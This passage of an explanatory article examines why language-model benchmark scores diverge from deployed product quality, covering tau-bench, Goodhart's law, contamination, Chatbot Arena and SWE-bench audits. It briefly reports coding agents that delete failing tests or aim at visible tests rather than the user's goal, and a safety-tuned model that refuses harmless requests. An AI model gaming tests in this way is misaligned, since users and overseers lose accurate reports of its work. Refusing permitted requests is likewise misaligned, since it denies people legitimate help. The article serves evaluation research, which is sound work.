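# Why benchmark scores can diverge from production quality, and when continuous model-based evaluation is used instead

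## What a benchmark score measures and what production quality means

A language model benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that the tasks and the scoring rule stay fixed. They are usually public, so anyone can run a new model on them and compare its score with those of older models. Companies that build products on language models use these scores to choose between models, but they want production quality, which is how well a deployed system serves the purposes of its users and its operator on the requests it actually receives. A model can gain ten points on a benchmark without improving the product built on it. Many organisations therefore also test their systems on their own cases at every change, and on samples of live traffic, a practice known as continuous evaluation.

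### One benchmark task

τ-bench ("tau-bench") is a convenient specimen, because it imitates a job that companies really do hand to language models. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one of the shop tasks a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. Davis will settle for whichever option saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts.

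That situation is the input. A second language model plays Davis from a written instruction, and the system under test sees only the messages this simulated customer types. The model being compared, for instance OpenAI's GPT-4o, runs inside a harness, the software that turns a model into a working system (some researchers call it a scaffold). This harness consists of a prompt containing the shop's policy, fifteen tools (most of them for reading or changing the shop's records), and a loop that lets the model take up to thirty actions.

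The grader then decides whether an output is good. It can be a test, a rule, a person or another language model. τ-bench uses a rule with two parts. One part checks whether the shop's database after the conversation matches the single correct final state, in which Davis has returned the bottle and exchanged nothing. The other searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two savings in dollars. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

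The published score is the average reward over all tasks and repeated attempts. GPT-4o scored 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. The average doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds. GPT-4o had a less than 25% chance of solving a shop task in all eight attempts. A reward of 1 also doesn't guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue the return without first asking Davis to confirm it, which would break the shop's policy but still pass.

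### One real request

A customer might write to a real shop's support assistant, "Second bottle that leaks. I want my money back, and I've moved since." The assistant may use the same model that was tested on the benchmark, but almost everything else differs from the benchmark.

The input is vaguer than a benchmark question because nobody wrote it to have exactly one right answer. The customer might want a refund for one bottle or both, and the change of address might matter. The harness is now the shop's product, with its own prompt, a search over its help pages, a link to the payment system, a limit on refunds, a rule for passing difficult cases to staff, and perhaps a record of the first complaint.

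The shop has no ready-made grader that holds the correct final database, so it has to build a grader itself. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how one might evaluate a refund. Software checks that the ticket is closed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and stayed under $100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A language model then judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

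Averaging is also harder, because the shop has no fixed list of requests to average over and must decide how much weight to give each kind of error. It may count a wrongly refused refund as far worse than a curt tone. The purposes of user and operator can also conflict. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic considers it the better solution for the user, but an airline might consider it a failure.

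### Constructs, metrics and construct validity

Arguments about evaluation often confuse four concepts, defined here as in *Results-Actionability Gap*, an interview study of product teams by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026). A construct is the quality someone cares about, such as helpfulness. A measurement is a procedure that makes the construct observable, such as an expert's verdict or a comparison of databases. A metric is a measurement that yields a number. A criterion is the threshold at which the result counts as good enough.

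For τ-bench, the construct is roughly the ability to serve customers while following company rules, and the metric is the share of tasks passed. The benchmark has no criterion for what score is good enough, so a shop can't decide from a score of 61.2% alone whether to put the system in front of customers. A shop that requires 99% of refunds to be correct has set that criterion itself.

Construct validity, a concept from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A person's height can be measured directly, but a model's capability has to be inferred from indicators, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) illustrate this inference with GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks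 are school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match exactly. Each step of the inference can fail, because a model may have memorized the problem, or may reason correctly but give the answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

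Validity depends on the conclusion drawn from a test as much as on the test itself. The same τ-bench score may be decent evidence that one model follows written rules better than another, but poor evidence that a particular shop's customers will be satisfied.

### Models and products, stored cases and live traffic

Model evaluation measures what a model can do, ideally independent of the software around it, while product evaluation measures how the whole system performs, including the harness, the interface and the way people use it. A benchmark score doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a model needs some harness to run on an agent benchmark, but people usually read the score as a fact about the model.

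Scores on ComtradeBench, a benchmark of fetching and cleaning trade records, largely reflected the test harness rather than the models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) re-examined its leaderboard, where two leading models had identical mean scores of 97.5. A script containing no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which left the models very little to do.

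The harness is a nuisance when the goal is to measure the model alone. In that case, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running the model in several harnesses and reporting how much the results vary. Someone about to deploy a particular model and harness together can treat the harness as part of what the test measures.

Evaluations also differ in when they run and what data they use. Offline evaluation runs a system on stored cases, normally before release, while online evaluation measures it on live traffic afterwards. Anthropic's guide describes the tradeoffs. Offline tests can run at every code change without affecting customers, but they create false confidence if the stored cases don't resemble real use. Live monitoring shows what users actually do, but problems reach users before they are detected, and live traffic comes without reference answers. Static benchmarks are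 always offline, but not all offline tests are benchmarks. For example, a company can test its complete product offline by replaying last month's requests through it.

### The gap as a sum of three differences

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as a function of the model, the harness and the scorer. If we add the set of requests as a fourth variable, we can divide the gap between a score and production quality into parts.

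Hold the model fixed. Let *b* stand for the benchmark's harness and *p* for the real product, *B* for the benchmark's tasks and *L* for live requests. *S* is the published score. *V*(*h*, *D*) is the true value of the outputs that harness *h* produces on requests *D*: the percentage that a fully informed judge would accept, given the purposes of users and operator. Nobody observes *V* directly. It plays the part of the "true score" in measurement theory, from which, as *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) puts it, an invalid metric deviates systematically. The three differences are:

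- grader gap = *S* − *V*(*b*, *B*)
- task gap = *V*(*b*, *B*) − *V*(*b*, *L*)
- system gap = *V*(*b*, *L*) − *V*(*p*, *L*)

In the sum, *V*(*b*, *B*) and *V*(*b*, *L*) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel. This leaves *S* − *V*(*p*, *L*), the score minus production quality.

An invented example makes this concrete. Each row of the table changes one thing from the row above.

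| Quantity | Requests | Harness | Standard applied | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | benchmark | benchmark's | benchmark's grader | 80 |
| *V*(*b*, *B*) | benchmark | benchmark's | true value | 65 |
| *V*(*b*, *L*) | live | benchmark's | true value | 50 |
| *V*(*p*, *L*) | live | real product | true value | 55 |

The total gap is 80 − 55 = 25 points, made up of a grader gap of 15, a task gap of 15 and a system gap of −5. The system gap is negative because the real product, with its order history and help pages, does better on live requests than the benchmark's bare harness would. Good product engineering can offset part of the other two gaps.

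Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a similar sum in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, where they built a new test set for the ImageNet image benchmark and split the change in error into three terms. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, multiplies instead, so an evaluation that keeps 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal at its three stages keeps at most 42% overall. Caban offers this as a heuristic that assumes the stages are independent. The sum assumes only that the score and the true value are on the same scale, but it doesn't explain why a term is large.

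The order of the rows affects the size of each gap. Suppose the real product had no advantage on the benchmark's tasks, where its order history is useless, and so also scored 65 there. Swapping the harness first and the requests second would then give a system gap of 0 and a task gap of 10, though the total would still be 25.

Experiments on each factor give some idea of how much it can affect scores. For the grader, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because many of them require the database to stay unchanged. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 30% on the airline tasks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), though the comparison is loose because the harness was different. On ComtradeBench, Zhang and colleagues submitted invented records with tidy paperwork, and the original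 grader gave them 0.987, the same score as the correct records.

Grading errors can also make a benchmark score too low. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such errors and made the harness less restrictive, so the 53-point increase cannot all be attributed to the grader fixes.

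*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined the task gap by replacing τ-bench's simulated customers with real people on 18 shop tasks, while keeping GPT-4o as the agent and the same grading rule. On tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, its success rate fell to 39.0%. Some of the first shift is probably an artefact of picking tasks that had failed five times out of five, but that cannot explain the second. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so two shops with the same product but different customers can have different task gaps. These figures are still scores rather than true values, because the study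 kept τ-bench's flawed grading rule.

Evidence on the harness is more mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, in a standardised harness and at 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked how much of such a difference would appear between two runs of the same system. They put seven models through three production harnesses on a related benchmark and repeated many of the runs. On the larger task set, they could bound eight of twelve harness differences within 5 points. The exceptions went in opposite directions. The harness OpenCode trailed both rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model, but led one of them by 14 points with another model on the 45 hardest tasks. A harness difference measured with one model is therefore a poor guide to the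 difference with another. All of these comparisons also used benchmark tasks, and a shop's own tools may matter more on its own requests.

### Live requests change and the benchmark does not

*L* changes over time. Customers ask about gift receipts in December and about a faulty batch in the week after it ships, and the correct answer to an old question changes when the returns policy does. *B* stays as it was on the day of publication. In the invented example, suppose that the model and software stay the same, but a new product line brings in harder questions and both live values fall by 8 points. The model still scores 80 on *B*, while the product drops from 55 to 47, so the gap grows from 25 to 33. The entire increase is in the task gap.

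Shifts of this kind can be abrupt. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a question-answering system drew on a 2016 copy of Wikipedia. It was right about 70% of world leaders as of 2016 and 4% as of 2018. Recht and colleagues faced the same problem with photographs. Because cars and mobile phones had changed so much in a decade, the researchers took new test images only from roughly the same years as the originals.

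Replacing a benchmark's tasks every few months would narrow this part of the gap, but it would also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. The tasks were kept the same to allow that comparison.

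## How optimising for a score can raise it without improving deployments

Keeping a benchmark's tasks fixed also gives developers a fixed target. The worry that they will hit the target without making their models more useful rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Buyers, investors and the press reward developers for high scores.
2. Some ways of raising a score do not raise production quality.
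3. Those ways often cost less than improving the product.

If all three hold, scores will tend to rise faster than quality. This can happen without cheating, because a team that keeps every training change that raises the score, and drops the rest, will keep some changes that help only on the benchmark.

High benchmark scores can bring rewards. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a poor result on a speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to a loss of funding for AI research, and how a neural network's win on ImageNet in 2012 revived the field. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose their mix of training data, their training settings and which version of a model to release, according to RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

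### Goodhart's law

The concern that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had picked. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that an observed pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

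Most benchmarks become less reliable when people optimise for them, but they don't become worthless, so Strathern's wording is too strong. How much reliability a benchmark loses depends on the mechanism. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. A developer who releases the highest-scoring version of a model makes the same kind of choice, since the top score is usually partly due to luck.

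In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. Suppose a safety test counts how many dangerous requests a model refuses. Among ordinary models, those with higher counts may well have better judgement. But a developer who trains hard for a perfect count can end up with a model that also refuses safe requests, such as a question about which cleaning products people shouldn't mix.

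Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality. But selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a person or an AI system actively games the measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated this as a future problem, because the models in its experiments were too weak to do it. Coding agents have since made it a practical concern. *ImpossibleBench* describes an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looks for subtler cases. The agent can see tests that check each feature of a program separately, but not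 tests that use the features together, as a real user would. An agent that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones has worked towards the tests rather than the user's goal. A company that tunes its product against its own grader can have the same problem.

### Why the top scorer is usually less exceptional than its score

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that each model's score is its quality plus noise, and that the two are independent. Noise here means anything that moves the score without moving quality, such as lucky guesses or a harness that happens to suit the model. For a model that scores *s* points above average, the best straight-line prediction of its quality is

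*s* × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

points above average. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a score 10 points above average predicts quality only 5 points above average. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, the prediction rises to 8 points.

Under these assumptions, a buyer who picks the top scorer still does better than one who picks at random, but this result depends on the assumptions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, with the measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is weak and higher scores still predict higher quality. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very high quality, the relationship reverses among the top scores, where a higher score predicts lower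 quality. A leaked answer key could produce such discrepancies, because most models would gain nothing from it and a few would gain enormously.

### Picking the best of ten equal variants

Reporting the best score among several variants can inflate the result even when the developer hasn't tailored the model to the benchmark. Suppose a developer trains ten variants, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 3.2 points too high. The developer reports roughly 73% for a model that is right 70% of the time for customers. With 27 variants, the expected excess is about 4.1 points.

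This calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent, as if each had answered its own 500 questions. In practice they all answer the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises every variant's score, and picking the best one benefits only from the luck that the variants don't share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess falls by half, to about 1.6 points.

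*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, suggests that the shared part can be large. Rerunning the agents barely changed their overall scores, and most of the uncertainty came from which tasks the benchmark included. A developer who reran the whole test and published the best overall score would therefore gain little. Choosing the best of five attempts at each task separately would raise scores far more, from 67.3% to 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 46.5% to 66.7% for the less consistent Claude Fable 5.1. A customer who asks once, and has no answer key for picking the best attempt, should expect results closer to the lower figures.

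### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Because visitors keep submitting new requests, Chatbot Arena should be harder to optimise for than a static benchmark.

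In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and found many unreleased models being tested privately, including 10 from Google and 27 that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Providers could test several variants and publish only the best score.

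The study's estimate of how much this helps is its weakest part. The estimate relies on a simulation, and the text gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The researchers also tested the strategy on the leaderboard itself. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The study discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

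Another experiment tested whether training on data from Chatbot Arena improves a model's performance there more than elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained the same base model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the site. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 66.5% to 64.4% and then 65.9%. The researchers interpreted this as evidence of overfitting. The gains were narrow, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether people chatting with the model would have found it more helpful.

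Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, disputes much of the study. It points out that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the size of the gain. It estimates a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It adds that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error, that any provider may test variants if there is capacity, and that it published its testing policy in March 2024. It also objects that ArenaHard doesn't represent the live leaderboard, because it uses fixed prompts and a model-based grader. Arena did promise that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived after release.

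Arena seems to have the stronger argument about the size of the selection effect. A provider that picks its best-scoring variant exploits luck within the margin of error, so the overlapping margins don't refute the mechanism. But new votes average out that luck, whereas a static benchmark score doesn't change unless someone writes new questions.

New votes can't correct for a model that its developer has tailored to the voters. The news site The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and that the unoptimised model did significantly worse there. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the high-ranking version was not the one Meta released to the public.

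### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge collections of web text and people post benchmark questions in code repositories, papers and forums. Training adjusts the model to predict what comes next in a text, so if a question appears in the data followed by its answer, the model becomes more likely to produce that answer when tested on that question.

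Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark's questions and would otherwise get 60% right. It will score 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%, which is 8 points too high. Memorised answers are still correct, so even a perfect grader would accept them. Of the three differences in the previous section, contamination widens the task gap but does not change the grader gap.

Developers may not notice when the data for a late stage of training overlaps with a benchmark. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that the overlap lowers the model's prediction error and raises its benchmark accuracy, just as a real improvement would. Detecting the problem takes a measurement from outside the training process, such as a version of the benchmark that the developer has withheld from training.

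*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by the research groups Xinxu AI and GAIR, describes a more direct method. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full with its reference answer, and neither had appeared in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

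The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91% to 17%, which is unlikely to be its real ability. The true ranking is therefore uncertain, but the original one can't be trusted either. The method also can't show how the questions got into the training data, or prove that a model with no detected leaks wasn't trained on benchmark questions.

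*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines contamination more broadly, to include exposure to the kind of material a test draws on, even if the model never saw the test questions. It notes that such training may be intentional. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that one model can outscore another because it has had more practice at the task. A proposed remedy, "train-before-test", is to give every model practice on the task before comparing them. On reasoning tasks, however, the results can depend heavily on which practice material the evaluator chooses.

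### Tuning to benchmarks in 2026

Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for instance by generating similar tasks or guessing what the grader rewards. The slang for this is "benchmaxxing". One way to look for it is to change familiar tasks slightly. DeepSWE is a programming benchmark of 113 tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks to make a new benchmark, MaxxBench. One change required lowercase filenames.

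*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of each drop may simply be due to the changed tasks being harder. Both models still solved most of the changed tasks, so most of their skill carried over.

They also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to reproduce rules from the hidden tests of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When it solved tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. A language model counted these cases, so some may be mistakes. But Joachim Schaeffer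 and Tilman Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the model kept applying the rule, which is hard to explain as a good guess about what the task required.

A developer can improve its apparent lead without changing the model. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in a single week of September 2026. Their new models scored between 67.4% and 75.4% on DeepSWE, but the figures did not come from one controlled experiment. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. Marie warns that a new model may get a fresh run with the newest harness and a carefully chosen configuration, while its rivals appear with older or lower-effort results. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3%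 in Meta's. Both tables name the same model, so differences in setup probably explain much of the gap.

### How well the argument holds up

Customers also reward quality, because they pay for products that work and leave if a model disappoints them, so a developer can't let scores and quality diverge without limit. Llama 4 supports this up to a point, since Meta made its admission after users complained. But customers discover a model's quality only after choosing it, and the score influences that choice. Small differences are also hard to notice. A shop would need to grade roughly 3,500 conversations with each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting that one succeeds 70% of the time and the other 73%.

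Training to raise a benchmark score can also teach real skills. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) searched the training text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark item. On one benchmark, AdvancedIF, the model still gained 7.8 points after the researchers removed the only overlapping item. *How2Everything* (2026) tested whether models that improved at writing how-to instructions had merely learned the expected format. The same reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a model early in its initial training and 20.3 points to the fully trained one. If the models had learned only the format, the early one should have gained about as much. These results are good evidence that not every gain is empty, but some still could be, and both studies measured improvement on benchmarks rather than in deployed products.

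Raising a score without improving deployments looks hardest when the test is private. A developer can't train on questions it can't see, and evaluators such as Scale Labs keep some of their datasets private to prevent overfitting. Secrecy is a strong defence against contamination but does less against selection, because a developer that can submit ten variants to a private test can still publish the best result. Developers can also still practise on similar tasks once they know the style of the test.

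*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that private ones were no better than public ones at continuing to separate the top models. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 were private and the top models may get similar scores on a test because they have all mastered it.

Even when developers can't use shortcuts to raise a score, they have reason to optimise for it. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, calls raising scores "expensive" but says that developers have a much clearer method for doing so than for building meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Developers are therefore more likely to favour the score because they get feedback sooner than because raising it costs less. They can run a benchmark before release to see whether a change raised the score, but to find out whether it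 helped customers, they have to release it and gather enough live traffic to measure the difference.

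## A worked case in which code passed the tests but fell short in practice

In programming, researchers have checked benchmark scores against the judgement of open-source maintainers, who review each proposed change to a project, decide whether to accept it, and would have to maintain the resulting code. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic put scores from one version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in their launch announcements.

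### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

Each SWE-bench task begins with an issue, a bug report or request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The issues come from 12 Python projects, and developers had already resolved them through pull requests, which are proposed code changes that often include new tests. The model under test receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. It is not given the tests or the developer's own fix, known as the gold patch.

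The model has to write its own patch, a set of edits to the code. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This design's weak point is that developers wrote the tests to check their own fix and had no reason to make them work for anyone else's. In 2024, OpenAI tried to address this by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed fair, which became SWE-bench Verified.

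### What engineers found in the hardest tasks

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining failures could have come from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

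In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one particular solution. One example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a piece of software. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for the diagram to show something like "a : String". The developer who fixed this put part of the work in a new function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but its name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can make pyreverse draw the right diagram and still fail, because Python stops with an import error before the tests check any diagram.

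In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for behaviour the description didn't ask for. One pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues in a single function. The benchmark's task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models correctly fix the described issue and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Picking difficult tasks helped the audit find tests that reject correct work, but it excluded tasks whose tests were so weak that o3 passed them every time.

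### Models that already knew the fix

A model trained on the original fix can pass a test that requires a detail missing from the task description. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on this task included a recollection that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An equally good programmer who had never read the release notes would probably have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

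OpenAI then looked for this kind of contamination in models from three companies by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. One task involved another Django bug, in which validation accepted usernames that ended with a line break. Gemini, given little more than the task's identification number, reproduced the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from code that a fix in the astronomy library Astropy had removed. GPT-5.2-Chat saw a fragment of the description for another Django task and produced the exact condition that the fix had added.

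The questioner could see the gold patch and could have revealed the answer, so OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions. However, OpenAI didn't publish a rate for each model, so we can't tell from the examples how many points each model gained from memory.

Digital Applied (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 led a leaderboard of almost entirely self-reported results, with 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A model with that score fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found flawed. Some of those 82 may be very hard rather than flawed, and a model can sometimes guess a function's name from a project's naming conventions. Still, good engineering alone seems unlikely to explain all 57 passes.

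### SWE-Bench Pro and tasks that are too easy

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

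The Pro audit also looked for tests that cover too little of the requested change and so let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this label more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found the problem in only 4.1%. The Django username bug can show how such tests miss an incomplete fix. Django had two username validators, one for plain English characters and one for international ones, and both had the fault. If the hidden tests had tried only the English one, a patch that repaired that validator alone would have passed, and websites using the other would have kept accepting bad usernames.

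A broken task can therefore raise a score as easily as lower it. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks. The engineers judged more tasks than that to be broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. They named weak tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the broken tasks it passed had a different main fault, such as an unstated requirement. The model may have inferred those requirements from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered them.

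Tests added to improve weak coverage can be too strict. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that generated stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified from the official fixes. Its makers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and repaired overfitted tests in 53. Because the stronger tests still derive from the official fixes, they can require behaviour that the issue doesn't specify.

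Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings on both benchmarks without labels for the individual tasks. Outsiders can easily verify the examples OpenAI published, but they can't check the other judgements behind its percentages or recalculate any model's score with the broken tasks removed. This matters because OpenAI also competes on these leaderboards.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

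Even a perfect set of tests would check only what the code does. A maintainer also has to read the code, fit it into the project and change it later. The research organisation METR (2026) therefore asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

METR recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest, which are three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed and served as a separate check. The changes came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub much as they normally would, but they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They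 either accepted the change or requested revisions and gave a reason.

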